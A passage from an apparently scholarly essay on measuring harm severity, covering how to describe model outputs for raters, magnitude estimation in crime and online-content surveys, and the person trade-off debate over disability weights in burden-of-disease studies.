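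The specialist who writes the descriptions can then influence the scores, which is what worried Lynch and Danner. To check how large this influence is, two specialists can independently describe the same sample of outputs, and different groups of raters can score the two sets. If the scores differ greatly, the specialists need stricter rules for writing descriptions. Summaries work less well when the harm comes from reading the text, as with a threat or a racist insult. "The model insults the user" is no more informative than the label "robbery", so raters usually need to see the exact words of such outputs.

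Raters may also need earlier parts of the conversation. "You can take two more tablets" may be good advice for someone who has taken one and fatal for someone who has taken twenty. The description should include whatever changes the outcome. If the score measures damage, anything that is relevant only to the user's motive belongs in the separate record of intent.

The consequences should be specific. "Dangerous medical advice" could describe either of these cases:

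- A woman follows the advice and takes too much of a common painkiller for four days. Her liver fails, and she needs a transplant.
- A man follows the advice and has an upset stomach for one day. He recovers fully.

Each description gives the harm, the number of people affected, how long it lasts and the prospect of recovery. Neither includes fear or distress, although the woman would surely feel both. Given the hearing loss revision, it would be risky to add distress to one description but not others. The builder should decide once whether distress belongs in the score and apply that decision to every description.

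Summaries also protect raters. Reading accounts of child abuse or torture for hours can be distressing, and a factual summary spares most raters the full text. A few trained people would still have to read it, and they should be able to take breaks and refuse items. The builder should record refusals, because if the people most disturbed by an output decline to rate it, the average will come only from those who were less disturbed.

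### A rewording test

Before using the scores, a builder can measure how much they depend on wording. One way is to choose 20 descriptions across the range of severity and write two more versions of each. One is a paraphrase, which gives the same facts in different words. The other is an extended version, which adds one realistic consequence the original left out, such as the loneliness of a person who has gone deaf. The builder then randomly assigns raters to versions, so that each rater sees only one version of any description.

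Suppose raters score three versions of a description from 0 to 100, and the means are 40 for the original, 43 for the paraphrase and 62 for the extended version, which adds a consequence. With 50 raters per version and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between two means is 20 × √(2/50) = 4 points. The 3-point difference between the original and the paraphrase could easily be due to chance, but the 22-point difference for the added consequence is too large for that. To detect a difference of 5 points at two standard errors, the builder would need about 128 raters per version.

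Some raters should also score the original twice, some time apart, because the same person can score identical text differently. In another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a model at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. If raters' individual scores differ as much between two readings of the original as between the original and the paraphrase, the wording is probably not the main problem.

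When a paraphrase changes the mean rating, the writer should find the word responsible and replace it with a more neutral one, or use the average over several phrasings. When adding a consequence changes the mean, the writer should include it in the description if it is typical of the harm and part of what the score measures, and check related descriptions for the same omission. A rare consequence should have its own description.

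The builder should save the exact text that raters saw with each score. Salomon and colleagues report that they added incontinence to all four descriptions of spinal cord injury, but only one of the four mentions it in the list in *Global and Regional Burden of Disease 2000–2015*. The weights for all four increased, and a reader who has only that list can't tell which wording the raters judged.

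## Asking for ratios: magnitude estimation

Once the descriptions are ready, the builder has to choose what to ask raters about them. The most direct way to get a ratio scale is to ask for ratios, a method called magnitude estimation. If the reference case, or modulus, has a score of 10, a harm that seems twice as bad gets 20. Scores have no upper limit, so a rater can answer 7,000.

### Free numbers and how to average them

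Magnitude estimation comes from psychophysics, which studies how sensations depend on physical stimuli such as light and sound. S. S. Stevens, who named the ordinal, interval and ratio scales, developed the method in the 1950s. In *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, Stevens (1958) listed category rating as a method for interval scales, because observers try to space the steps evenly, and magnitude estimation as a method for ratio scales, because observers try to make their numbers proportional to what they perceive. Both classifications depend on the observers succeeding.

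Stevens thought they did, because their answers followed a simple rule. For brightness, loudness, heaviness and length, equal ratios between stimuli produced equal ratios between sensations. This is the power law:

perceived magnitude = k × (physical magnitude)ⁿ

The constant k depends only on the units, while the exponent n differs between senses. The exponent is about one third for the brightness of a patch of light, so a patch needs about eight times as much light to look twice as bright (8^⅓ = 2). It is close to 1 for the length of a line. A power law is a straight line with slope n on a graph with logarithmic axes.

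Researchers usually average the answers with the geometric mean. As *S. S. Stevens Revisited* explains, they take the logarithm of each number and average the logarithms. They then convert the result back. Suppose two raters score two model outputs without a modulus:

| | Output A | Output B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Rater 2 | 100 | 400 | 4.0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 55 | 210 | 3.8 |
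| Geometric mean | 31.6 | 89.4 | 2.8 |

The arithmetic means depend mostly on Rater 2, who uses larger numbers. If Rater 2 had divided both answers by ten, the ratio of the arithmetic means would have dropped to 3.0, but the ratio of the geometric means would still be 2.8. The geometric mean gives both raters' ratios equal influence, as long as each rater rates both outputs.

The geometric mean also reduces the effect of extreme answers, though it doesn't remove it. If three raters answer 20, 40 and 160, the arithmetic mean is 73 and the geometric mean is 50. If the third rater answers 16,000 instead, the arithmetic mean rises to 5,353 and the geometric mean to 234, while the median stays at 40. Stevens advised using the median when in doubt about which average to choose.

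Zeros are a worse problem, because zero has no logarithm. *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons* (Trynes, 1993) cites a complaint by Collins that earlier crime researchers had not said how they handled zeros. The choice affects the average. If nine raters answer 10 and one answers 0, replacing the zero with 1 gives a geometric mean of 7.9, but replacing it with 0.01 gives 5.0. It is safer to use the median, or to report the share of zeros separately.

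### From brightness to delinquency

Sellin and Wolfgang applied the method to crime for their 1964 index. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics report, they first had 17 people rate 141 offence descriptions on a seven-step scale, in a trial. They based the index on 21 descriptions, which students at the University of Pennsylvania rated both on an 11-step scale and with numbers of their own choosing.

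Normandeau, who repeated part of the study in Montreal, explains that Sellin and Wolfgang preferred magnitude estimation because raters choose their own numbers, whereas the experimenter sets the limits and steps of a category scale. On an 11-point scale, for example, a rater who has given one killing an 11 cannot rate a massacre any higher.

When researchers plot average category ratings against average magnitude estimates of the same cases, the points typically form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Raters use several steps of the category scale to separate mild cases and have few left for severe ones. In experiments on the senses, both kinds of answer follow power functions, but the exponent for category ratings is typically about half as large.

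Supporters of magnitude estimation take this bend as a sign that category scales compress the differences between severe cases. But it could also mean that people judge only how far apart two cases are, and that letting them choose any number exaggerates the distances between severe cases. At least one of the two scales is distorted, but we can't tell which from the bend alone.

A physical measure would help settle the question, but most crimes don't have one. Theft is the exception, because its dollar value is known. The Bureau of Justice Statistics researchers acknowledged that ratings alone could not confirm the power law for other offences, and that extending it to them required an assumption.

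### The 1977 survey

The National Survey of Crime Severity extended the method from students to the general public. Over six months from July 1977, interviewers told the 60,000 participants that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a score of 10 and asked them to score other crimes in proportion. Early trials had suggested that people answered best with only 15 to 20 items, so the researchers spread the 204 items over twelve forms. Each form had 25 items, including five practice items that everyone received. The practice items included the bicycle theft, truancy, which ended up with the lowest score, and a bomb that kills 20 people, which ended up with the highest.

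The bicycle's 10 does not appear in the results. The researchers converted all scores into multiples of the score for stealing one dollar. The published list contains no theft of one dollar, but it does contain five larger thefts from outside a building:

| Value stolen | Score |
|---|---|
| $10 | 1.7 |
| $50 | 2.9 |
| $100 | 3.6 |
| $1,000 | 6.9 |
| $10,000 | 10.9 |

A power function with an exponent of about 0.27 fits these scores well. Extended down to one dollar, it gives a score of almost exactly 1, which is probably how the researchers obtained their unit. On this curve, a theft must involve about 13 times as much money to count as twice as serious. The good fit is some evidence that the public can produce orderly numbers, but it does not establish that a score of 6.9 means twice the seriousness of 3.6, because the scores would still fit a power function if they were all raised to another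 power.

Some of the other scores are less orderly:

| Crime | Milder outcome | Score | Worse outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | No other physical injury | 25.8 | Injuries that need a doctor | 20.1 |
| Arson | $100,000 of damage | 24.9 | $500,000 of damage | 22.3 |
| Bomb in a public building | One person slightly injured | 33.0 | 20 people slightly injured | 30.5 |
| Beating with fists | No medical treatment | 7.3 | Hospital treatment | 6.9 |

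About 5,000 people answered each form, so chance probably doesn't explain the larger reversals. The researchers suggested that the reversals arose because nobody saw all 204 items, and people who rated the bomb that injured 20 people may not have seen the other version. If so, the other items on a form can shift a score by more than a quarter. Someone who splits model outputs between groups of raters should therefore include the same several items in every group, covering the whole range of severity, and not rely on small differences between outputs that different people rated.

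The list also shows an error in a comparison reported above. Kluin and colleagues wrote that a factory's pollution of a city's water scored higher with no victims mentioned than with one death. In the published list, the score is 13.0 with no victims mentioned, 19.9 with one death and 6.9 when one person falls ill without needing treatment. The pollution therefore scored higher with no victims mentioned than with the illness, which is surprising but still fits the explanation that raters imagine victims when the description leaves them out.

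The researchers found broad agreement between groups, with a few differences. Black respondents and members of other racial minorities generally gave lower scores than white respondents. Older people rated thefts of large amounts as more serious than younger people did, and victims of crime gave higher scores than non-victims. Men and women did not differ significantly in their overall pattern of scores.

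Two of these differences were reversed in studies that used other samples and questions. When Rossi and colleagues had 200 Baltimore residents sort crimes into nine levels in the early 1970s, black participants rated crime as slightly more serious than white participants did. Trynes cites two studies in which recent victims gave lower ratings than other people. The samples may have held different opinions, but the method may also have produced some of the differences.

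### Did the raters judge ratios?

Parton, Hansel and Stratton (1991), in *Measuring Crime Seriousness*, argued that the survey's version of magnitude estimation leaves most of its group differences without a clear interpretation. The fixed modulus, which required everyone to score a bicycle theft as 10, can cause this problem. Suppose two groups consider murder equally terrible, but the first cares twice as much about bicycle theft as the second, perhaps because its members need their bicycles to get to work. Since both must score the theft as 10, if the second group gives murder 1,000, the first will give it 500 and will appear to take murder less seriously.

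Converting the scores to multiples of a one-dollar theft makes comparisons between groups depend on how much a dollar is worth to each group. Pease, Ireson and Thorpe raised this objection to comparisons between countries, since a dollar buys more in some places than in others. It applies equally to rich and poor respondents in one country. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing ratios within each group, such as whether each considers murder 50 times as bad as an assault, provided that both groups use numbers in the same way.

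Parton and colleagues argued that some of the survey's results could mean that as many as a quarter of respondents did not make magnitude estimates at all. That is an upper bound, not a measured rate, but even a smaller share could matter. Suppose three quarters of raters think a killing is 100 times as bad as the bicycle theft and answer 1,000, while the rest treat the task as a rating out of 100 and answer 100. The geometric mean is 562, so the published ratio would be 56 instead of 100. The killing would still rank above the theft, but anyone using the scores as weights would underweight it by almost half.

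They also objected that some items mention people's social status unsystematically, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the crime. The published scores show how large this effect could be. A beating that puts the victim in hospital scores 6.9 when "a person" beats "a victim", 7.9 when a teenage boy beats his father, 15.9 when he beats his mother and 18.3 when a man beats his wife. It is reasonable for people to care who the attacker and victim are, but a scale of injury should not specify this in only some items. Finally, they considered the survey's method for building a weighted crime index less feasible than the alternatives.

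The survey's designers had tried to test the ratios by cross-modality matching. At Stony Brook University in New York, 40 students judged 30 crimes twice, once by giving numbers and once by drawing lines. If people can express the same ratios in both ways, a crime given twice the number of another should also get a line twice as long. Plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, the numbers and line lengths should then form a straight line with a slope of 1.

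The laboratory reported a slope of 0.98, but this is weak evidence because it first corrected the line lengths, and a footnote describes the correction as making the data conform to the expected slope of 1.0. Before the correction the slope was 1.6, meaning that a crime whose line was twice as long got about three times the number (2^1.6 ≈ 3).

Three smaller experiments had mixed results. In one, 15 students judged 15 crimes, and the slope did not differ from 1 with or without the correction. In another, also with 15 students, the uncorrected slope was 1.2. The third covered only very serious crimes, and its slope was 1.18 even after correction. In all four experiments, people ranked the crimes in nearly the same order whether they used numbers or lines, but the two methods sometimes gave different results for how much worse one crime was than another.

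Parton and colleagues reasonably considered these experiments irrelevant to the survey's method. The students first practised on lines and numbers, and a trained student in a laboratory may manage a task that confuses someone answering an interviewer at home. As a fallback, the survey's designers argued that the answers were worth collecting as a poll of public attitudes even if they did not form a proper scale. That is fair, but a poll is a much weaker basis than a ratio scale for adding up harms.

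Later researchers kept using the method. In *Judged seriousness of crime in New Zealand*, 115 Christchurch residents gave magnitude estimates for 25 crimes, described either by labels or by short stories. The two kinds of description gave highly correlated results. This supports the ordering of the crimes, and probably their rough spacing, but a high correlation doesn't show that the ratios agree. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 correlate at 0.98, although the first set spans a factor of 4 and the second a factor of 16. Harlow, Darley and Robinson (1995), in *The Severity of Intermediate Penal Sanctions*, had New Jersey residents judge the severity of 32 criminal sentences by cross-modality matching.

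Other critics question whether magnitude estimation yields a ratio scale at all. Trynes, following Marks and Duncan, argues that it has no absolute zero and so yields only an interval scale. Michell (1997) points out that calling an attribute a quantity is a theory about its structure. Length has the structure of a quantity, since two rods laid end to end have a predictable combined length. Whether severity has that structure is an open question, and raters can follow an instruction to use ratios whether or not it does. Someone building a severity scale can still treat the ratios as a working assumption, but should then check whether the conclusions hold if the true ratios are smaller or larger.

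### Fines for online content

The nearest precedent for scoring model outputs comes from social media. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, about 200 in each. The survey covered 66 kinds of content, from clickbait to images of child exploitation. Each person rated a random 33, so each kind got about 100 ratings per country.

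For each kind of content, participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it, how much Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content, and how upsetting it was on a five-point scale. The two money questions had no upper limit and no modulus. Jiang and colleagues averaged the answers to these two questions into a single severity score.

The two sets of ratings again had a curved relationship. Participants in the United States rated child exploitation imagery the most severe and "engagement abuse", such as clickbait, the least. On the five-point scale, these scored 4.68 and 2.48, a ratio of 1.88. When participants chose their own numbers, the ratio was almost 15. Jiang and colleagues concluded that five-point scales hide how much worse the worst content is, and that moderators who use them may give it too little priority.

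The conclusion is plausible, but neither ratio means much by itself. A five-point scale has no true zero, so if "not at all upsetting" counted as 0 instead of 1, the same answers would give 3.68 and 1.48, a ratio of 2.49. The two sets of questions also measure different things, since people may find a post only mildly upsetting and still want a heavy fine.

The ratio of 15 depends on two steps in the analysis. In one, the researchers capped the highest 5 percent of answers because some participants entered absurd amounts, in one case a fine of 10¹⁷ dollars. Some limit was necessary, but a cap can also shrink ratios that participants meant. If someone fines one post $100 and another $10,000, a cap of $1,000 reduces the ratio from 100 to 10.

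The second step was meant to make people and currencies comparable. The researchers rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000:

rescaled answer = 550,000 × (answer − person's lowest answer) / (person's highest answer − person's lowest answer)

They wrote that this preserved the relative relationships between each participant's ratings. It preserves the order of the ratings and the relative sizes of the differences between them, but generally not their ratios. If a participant fines three posts $100, $200 and $1,000, the rescaled answers are 0, 61,111 and 550,000. The third answer goes from five times the second to nine times the second, and the first goes from half the second to zero.

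Subtracting a person's lowest answer increases the ratios between their remaining answers, unless that lowest answer was already zero. The cap tends to make the overall ratio too small and the subtraction tends to make it too large, so the true figure could be above or below 15. Dividing each person's answers by a common reference, such as that person's average for a few items that everyone rated, would have been better. It would have kept the participant's three fines in the ratio 1 to 2 to 10.

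Jiang and colleagues also reported that severity grows exponentially with rank in every country. They sorted the 66 kinds from mildest to worst and fitted a curve, which explained between 89 and 95 percent of the variation. In the United States, each step up the ranking adds about 3 percent to severity. Over all 65 steps, this makes the worst kind 6.6 times as severe as the mildest, but the ratio in the data is 15, so the curve fits the middle better than the ends. The curve's shape also depends on which kinds are on the list. Adding 30 more kinds of spam would have made the bottom of the curve longer and flatter, even if the ratings of the original 66 stayed the same.

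The growth rates also differed, with a fitted range of about 7.5-fold in Vietnam and only 2.7-fold in India. Indian participants may see less difference between mild and severe content, but careless answers would also narrow the range. If everyone answered at random, all 66 kinds of content would have similar averages and the curve would be nearly flat.

No two countries produced the same ranking, and the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. People agreed most about the extremes. Clickbait was last or second to last in every country, while the rankings of marijuana sales had a standard deviation of more than 15 places. The ranks of posts that sexualise minors or depict self-injury differed by up to 45 places between countries. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because an item near the top or bottom of a list can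 move far in only one direction, and with 100 ratings per item, chance will reorder items with close scores. These effects don't easily explain a gap of 45 places.

The researchers sorted the eight countries into five groups and suggested that platforms might moderate by group. The grouping is weak because countries in different groups can also have similar rankings. The researchers paired Brazil with the United States and India with the Philippines, for example, but the rankings of the Philippines and the United States correlate at 0.84. They also warned against letting users' opinions determine policy, since users may not know what harm some content does.

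Fines are a poor way to score damage. A fine is a punishment, so raters may consider blame as well as harm. Perceived severity also doesn't rise in proportion to the size of the fine. If a fine has to be four times as large to feel twice as severe, a 15-fold difference in fines corresponds to only a 3.9-fold difference in severity (√15 ≈ 3.9). Asking directly how many times worse one outcome is than another avoids both problems, but gives raters no familiar unit.

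### Using the method for model outputs

Magnitude estimation is most useful when harms cover a huge range and the scores have to reflect it. On a five-step scale, a model output that leads to one death may get a 5, and so may one that leads to a thousand. Raters who can choose any number can express the difference, although they won't necessarily rate the second a thousand times as bad. If evaluators only need to sort a few dozen mildly bad outputs, the method takes raters a lot of effort for little gain.

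The modulus should be concrete and near the middle of the range, because a very mild one forces raters to use very large numbers for the worst harms. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics report, Stevens (1966), in *A metric for the social consensus*, suggested varying the modulus or dropping it, since any single reference can bias the answers. The same report warns that people without mathematical training may not recognise equal ratios. It gives 0.1:10 and 10:10,000 as an example of equal ratios, but the first is 1 to 100 and the second is 1 to 1,000. This error suggests that raters need practice with ratios, whether it is a misprint or a slip.

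Trynes recommends line lengths for this purpose because the correct answers are known. The builder shows raters lines of different lengths and asks for numbers proportional to those lengths. When plotted against the true lengths on logarithmic axes, a good rater's answers have a slope close to 1. Someone who gives 10, 20, 30 and 40 to lines of 10, 20, 40 and 80 millimetres ranks them correctly, but the slope is about 0.66. The builder can explain the mistake, let the rater try again, and set a rule in advance for excluding those who keep making it.

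A rater who passes the line test may still not use ratios for harms, so the builder should add checks that use the harm descriptions themselves. One check is to split the raters randomly into two halves and give each half a different number for the same modulus. Suppose the modulus is a day of upset stomach, worth 10 for one half and 50 for the other. If the first half gives liver failure an average of 800, the second should give it about 4,000. If both halves answer about 100, many raters are probably treating the task as a score out of 100. A histogram of the raw answers will often show the same problem, with many answers at 100 and almost none above.

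Another check is whether ratios multiply. Suppose a rater says that output B is four times as bad as A and, in a separate question, that C is three times as bad as B. Asked later to compare C with A, the rater should answer about 12 times. A rater who starts from A = 10 and adds instead would put B 30 points higher, at 40, and C another 20 points higher, at 60, and so would answer six times. No rater will be perfectly consistent, but if most answers are far below the product, the group is not using ratios.

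The hardest check is to ask raters about both ratios and differences. If four harms have severities of 10, 20, 70 and 100, the first two have the larger ratio (2 against 1.4) and the last two have the larger difference (30 against 10). Raters who can judge both should order the two pairs differently when the question changes. In experiments on loudness, people have tended to order pairs the same way under both instructions, as if they were making only one kind of comparison. If raters of model outputs do the same, the builder can't tell from their answers whether they are judging ratios or differences. The builder should then use the scores for ranking, and look for another way to establish how many mild harms equal a severe one.

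## Asking how many people: the person trade-off

In the person trade-off, researchers ask directly how many mild harms equal a severe one. Raters imagine they have a limited health budget and must choose between two programmes. The researchers vary the number of people in one programme until raters judge the two equally good. If raters consider curing 50 people of back pain for a year as valuable as curing 10 people of blindness, blindness counts as five times as severe as back pain.

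Patrick, Bush and Chen introduced the method in 1973 as the "equivalence of numbers". Nord, who later criticised the 2010 disability weights, renamed it the person trade-off in 1992 and recommended it because health officials have to choose between groups of patients. By contrast, hardly anyone has to decide in ordinary life how many points a burglary deserves. But raters who choose between groups of other people also apply their ideas about fairness, which caused problems for the burden study.

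### PTO1 and PTO2

For the 1996 version of the burden study, as Fox-Rushby (2002) explains in *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making*, a small international group of health professionals rated and discussed 22 conditions, including blindness and active psychosis. They answered two questions about each condition, known as PTO1 and PTO2. In both questions, one programme gives 1,000 healthy people an extra year of life. The questions differ in what the other programme does:

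| | The other programme | Disability weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTO1 | N people with the condition also get an extra year of life | 1 − 1,000/N | N = 8,000 gives 0.875 |
| PTO2 | N people live free of the condition for a year | 1,000/N | N = 5,000 gives 0.2 |

In the PTO1 example, the rater considers a year of life for 8,000 people with the condition as valuable as a year for 1,000 healthy people. A year with the condition is then worth one eighth of a healthy year, and the weight is the remaining seven eighths (0.875). In the PTO2 example, curing 5,000 people of blindness for a year is as valuable as a year of life for 1,000 healthy people, so each cure is worth a fifth of a healthy year.

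The researchers used the group's median as the weight for each of the 22 conditions. They then divided the 0-to-1 scale into seven classes of unequal width, placed several hundred other diseases in these classes, and gave each class the weight at its midpoint. Many diseases affect some patients more severely than others, so a disease's weight also depended on how its patients were spread over the classes. If 80 percent of patients were in a class with a weight of 0.1 and the rest in one with a weight of 0.4, the disease had a weight of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4). This method kept the number of difficult questions manageable, but any error in the 22 weights could spread to hundreds of other diseases.

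### How the consistency rule changed the answers

The researchers required each person's answers to PTO1 and PTO2 to give the same weight. Suppose a panel member believes that everyone's life is equally worth saving, whether or not they can see. For blindness, this person answers 1,000 to PTO1, which gives a weight of 0. The same person thinks that blindness is a real loss and answers 5,000 to PTO2, which gives a weight of 0.2. There is nothing confused about holding both views, but the rule does not allow it. The permitted pairs of answers include:

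| Weight for blindness | Answer to PTO1 | Answer to PTO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,111 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,010 | 100,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | No number is large enough |

To keep the PTO2 answer of 5,000, the panel member has to raise the PTO1 answer to 1,250. That means preferring to extend the lives of 1,000 sighted people over those of 1,200 blind people. Compromising on a lower weight weakens this preference but doesn't remove it. To keep valuing all lives equally, the panel member would have to say that no number of cures for blindness is worth a single year of life, which implies that blindness is no loss.

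### The 1999 dispute

In *The value of DALY life* (British Medical Journal), Arnesen and Nord (1999) argued that the rule forced people to give answers to PTO1 that violated their ethical beliefs and devalued the lives of disabled people. They also considered the resulting weights artefacts, because the two questions address different issues and the rule produces a compromise between them that nobody may believe.

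Part of Arnesen and Nord's evidence came from a workshop in Rotterdam in May 1998, where European researchers tried out the person trade-off questions. Arnesen and Nord sent a summary of the sessions and a few survey questions to what they called "the other 11 participants". Essink-Bot and colleagues, who had organised the workshop, replied on the journal's website that there had been 20 participants and an adviser. They asked why the survey had left them out, and suggested that Arnesen and Nord had feared their answers.

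In their rejoinder, Arnesen and Nord said that they wanted to know what the sessions were like for the people being trained, so it made no sense to ask the trainers. They added that the Dutch team had asked Arnesen in writing not to carry out the survey, and that the visiting teams from all six countries had had problems with the method. Leaving out the organisers was reasonable, although "the other 11 participants" sounds like everyone else in the room. A survey of 11 colleagues by two critics is weak evidence about how people in general respond to the method, but the conflict between the two questions follows from the formulas and doesn't depend on the survey.

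Essink-Bot and colleagues accepted that PTO1 and PTO2 are "simply different questions" that need not give the same values. But they argued that disability weights measure the severity of a health state, not the worth of disabled people's lives. Without the weights, they argued, nobody could show any benefit from preventing or curing a disability. All the money would then go to saving lives, which in their view would be the real discrimination against disabled people.

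They were right that a burden measure needs weights above zero. But PTO2 provides such weights without asking anyone to rank healthy and disabled people's lives, so their argument does not justify PTO1 or the consistency rule. Arnesen and Nord replied that they objected to the questions, whatever the DALY's designers intended. They also quoted an awkward passage from an earlier defence of the DALY, in which Murray and Acharya (1997) wrote that "after appropriate deliberation" people consistently prefer extending healthy people's lives to extending the lives of people in worse health.

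Murray and Acharya's defence has some merit, because first answers to difficult questions can be careless and discussion may improve them. But if the deliberation includes a rule that forbids anyone who thinks disability is bad from giving equal treatment, participants will stop giving it. Agreement between panels that followed this rule would not show what their members believed. By 1999 Murray and his colleagues had proposed a different approach.

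### Answers without the rule

*Trading people versus trading time* reports how members of the public answered similar questions with no such rule. The researchers recruited people in and around a small city in the American Midwest, at places such as an airport and a laundromat. They began with a time trade-off. Each rater imagined two 30-year-old friends, one who would live for 50 more years with a condition such as paraplegia and one who would live for fewer years in perfect health. A rater who considered 50 years with paraplegia as good as 40 years in perfect health would be valuing each year with paraplegia at 0.8 of a healthy year. That rater should then consider saving 125 people with paraplegia as good as saving 100 healthy people (100/0.8).

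The researchers then compared such predictions with the answers people gave when asked about numbers of people. The table gives the medians, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets:

| How many people equal 100 in the comparison group? | Predicted from the time trade-off | Person trade-off answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved of people with paraplegia, against 100 healthy lives saved | 130 (100 to 339) | 100 (100 to 100) |
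| Cures of spinal cord injury, against 100 healthy lives saved | 176 (100 to 583) | 135 (100 to 3,250) |
| Cures of moderate leg pain, against 100 cures of severe shortness of breath | 323 (131 to infinity) | 650 (250 to infinity) |

In the group asked about saving lives, at least half the people answered 100. Their time trade-offs predicted a median of 130, so they accepted that paraplegia makes life worse, but they did not think it made a life less worth saving. Taken as a PTO1 answer, 100 gives paraplegia a weight of 0. In the group asked about cures, the median of 135 gives a weight of 0.74. Under the burden study's rule, a person who held both typical views would have to say that it takes 386 people with paraplegia to equal 100 healthy people.

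Each group had only 20 to 22 people, and only in the first row is the difference between prediction and answer clearly larger than chance would produce. The answers about cures also varied widely. The middle half of them correspond to weights from 0.03 to 1, so surveying a few different people could easily have moved the median a long way. But the answers about lives hardly varied, and those are the answers that contradict Murray and Acharya's claim, at least for people who have not been through a panel discussion.

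### What happens after the weights are chosen

Dropping PTO1 removes the offensive question, but analysts can bring back its implication when they use the weights to calculate how many DALYs a treatment averts. In the burden study's own totals, a death at 60 with 20 years of remaining life counts as 20 years of life lost, whether or not the person was disabled. In the treatment calculation, however, saving a disabled person avoids 20 years of life lost but adds 20 years lived with a disability, so it appears to achieve less than saving someone without a disability.

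In *Measuring Health Burden without Discriminating Against the Disabled*, Esposito and Hassoun describe two cases involving a healthy person and a person with a disability weighted 0.6. Both are 60 and would otherwise live to 80. In the first case, both have heart attacks and doctors can treat only one. Saving the healthy person averts 20 DALYs, and saving the disabled person averts 8 (20 × 0.4). In the second case, the disabled person has a heart attack and will die without treatment, while the healthy person has a stroke and will survive with a disability weighted 0.7. Treating the stroke averts 14 DALYs (20 × 0.7) and treating the heart attack averts 8, so an official who wants to avert as many DALYs as possible would prevent the disability and let the disabled person die.

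This calculation gives the same result however people arrived at the 0.6. *Disability discrimination and patient sensitive health related quality of life* traces the problem to the aim of getting the most health for a given cost. It adds that many disabilities shorten life, so saving a disabled patient often gains fewer years even before anyone applies a weight.

Esposito and Hassoun propose to score being alive separately from being in good health. A year of life saved gets 1 point whoever lives it, and improving someone's health for a year gets up to 1 point more. Saving the disabled person then beats preventing the stroke, by 1 point to 0.7 for each year. Saving either heart attack patient scores the same, but only if analysts ignore the health a person loses by dying. If they include it, the healthy patient gets 2 points and the disabled patient 1.4, so the scoring again discriminates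 against the disabled patient.

Another proposal, by Nord, Ubel and others, gives every life-saving treatment a value of 1. The drawback is that saving a patient who has a mild disability then scores the same as saving that patient and also curing the disability. Esposito and Hassoun's method scores the combined treatment higher, at 1.2 for a disability weighted 0.2. But saving an otherwise healthy person still scores 1, although both patients would have died without treatment and both end up in full health. It seems impossible to value every life equally, give credit for every cure and also make the score depend only on how people end up.

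In *Can the value choices in DALYs influence global priority-setting?*, Arnesen and Kapiriri favour reporting years of life lost and years lived with disease separately, without weights, rather than combining them into one figure. Readers can then see which of the two a policy would reduce. They still have to decide how to compare the two, but they can't mistake someone else's value judgement for a medical fact.

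### The Pareto argument

Economists raised a different objection, based on what patients want for themselves. Under the Pareto principle, a change is an improvement if at least one person prefers it and nobody else is worse off. Østerdal (2004) proved in *QALYs, person trade-offs, and the Pareto principle* that totals weighted by person trade-offs generally violate this principle.

Suppose a patient considers a year with some condition as good as half a year in full health. An operation would cure the condition but shorten the patient's remaining life from ten years to six. The patient wants the operation, because ten years with the condition are worth only five healthy ones to them. Now suppose the public, in a question like PTO1, considers a year of life for 1,500 people with the condition as valuable as a year for 1,000 healthy people. An official who relies on this answer counts each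 year with the condition as two thirds of a healthy year. Ten such years are then worth 6.7 healthy years, which is more than six, so the official rejects the operation even though the patient wants it and nobody gains from the rejection.

The mismatch occurs because the public's answer reflects both how bad people think the condition is and how fairly they think society should treat those who have it. Østerdal shows how to separate these two judgements, given some assumptions. If a year with the condition is worth half a healthy year to the patient, a public that cared only about total health would have answered 2,000. The answer of 1,500 suggests that people also want to avoid inequality. Raising each person's healthy years to a power of about 0.58 before adding them up reproduces the 1,500, since 0.5^0.58 is about two thirds. On this view, researchers can use the person trade-off to learn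 about fairness, but should not use it to measure how bad the condition is.

Taken strictly, the theorem rules out far more than the person trade-off, because it requires the weights to match every individual's own preferences. People differ, so any single set of weights will sometimes go against someone's preferences. Østerdal accepts that, when information is limited, it is reasonable to assume people have the same preferences. He also assumes that DALYs measure a loss of welfare when he applies the argument to them. The researchers who chose in 2010 to measure health alone could reply that they never meant to describe what patients want. That reply works for a table of disease burden, but not for an official who uses the table to decide about operations.

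Østerdal also defends the logic behind the consistency rule. Mansley and Elbasha had criticised it because the two questions can give different answers under other views of social welfare. Østerdal replies that those views conflict with the Pareto principle, and that PTO1 and PTO2 must give the same weight if simply adding up healthy years is the right way to measure welfare. The two questions are therefore a good test of whether people accept adding up healthy years. When people's answers disagree, the researcher learns that they don't accept it, and making them change their answers removes that evidence.

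### Do the numbers multiply?

Ratios should multiply in person trade-offs, as they should in magnitude estimates. Researchers call this multiplicative transitivity, and experiments have found that people's answers violate it.

This failure matters in practice because a condition's weight then depends on whether raters compare it with saving a life directly or through another condition. Suppose raters say that 10 cures of a mild condition equal 1 cure of a worse one, and that 5 cures of the worse one equal 1 life saved. The mild condition then has a weight of 0.02 (1/50). If the same raters say, when asked directly, that only 20 cures of the mild condition equal 1 life saved, its weight is 0.05 (1/20). For a common disease, that difference would change the estimated burden by a factor of 2.5.

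Answers can also change a great deal during a session. *Cross-national agreement on disability weights* by Schwarzinger et al. (2003) reports that in the European Disability Weights Project, the figure for severe asthma changed by 529,000 people between the first answers and those after group discussion, probably because a few raters had given enormous numbers. Medians would reduce their influence, but a builder should still save the first answers so that others can see how much the discussion changed them.

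### The multi-method approach

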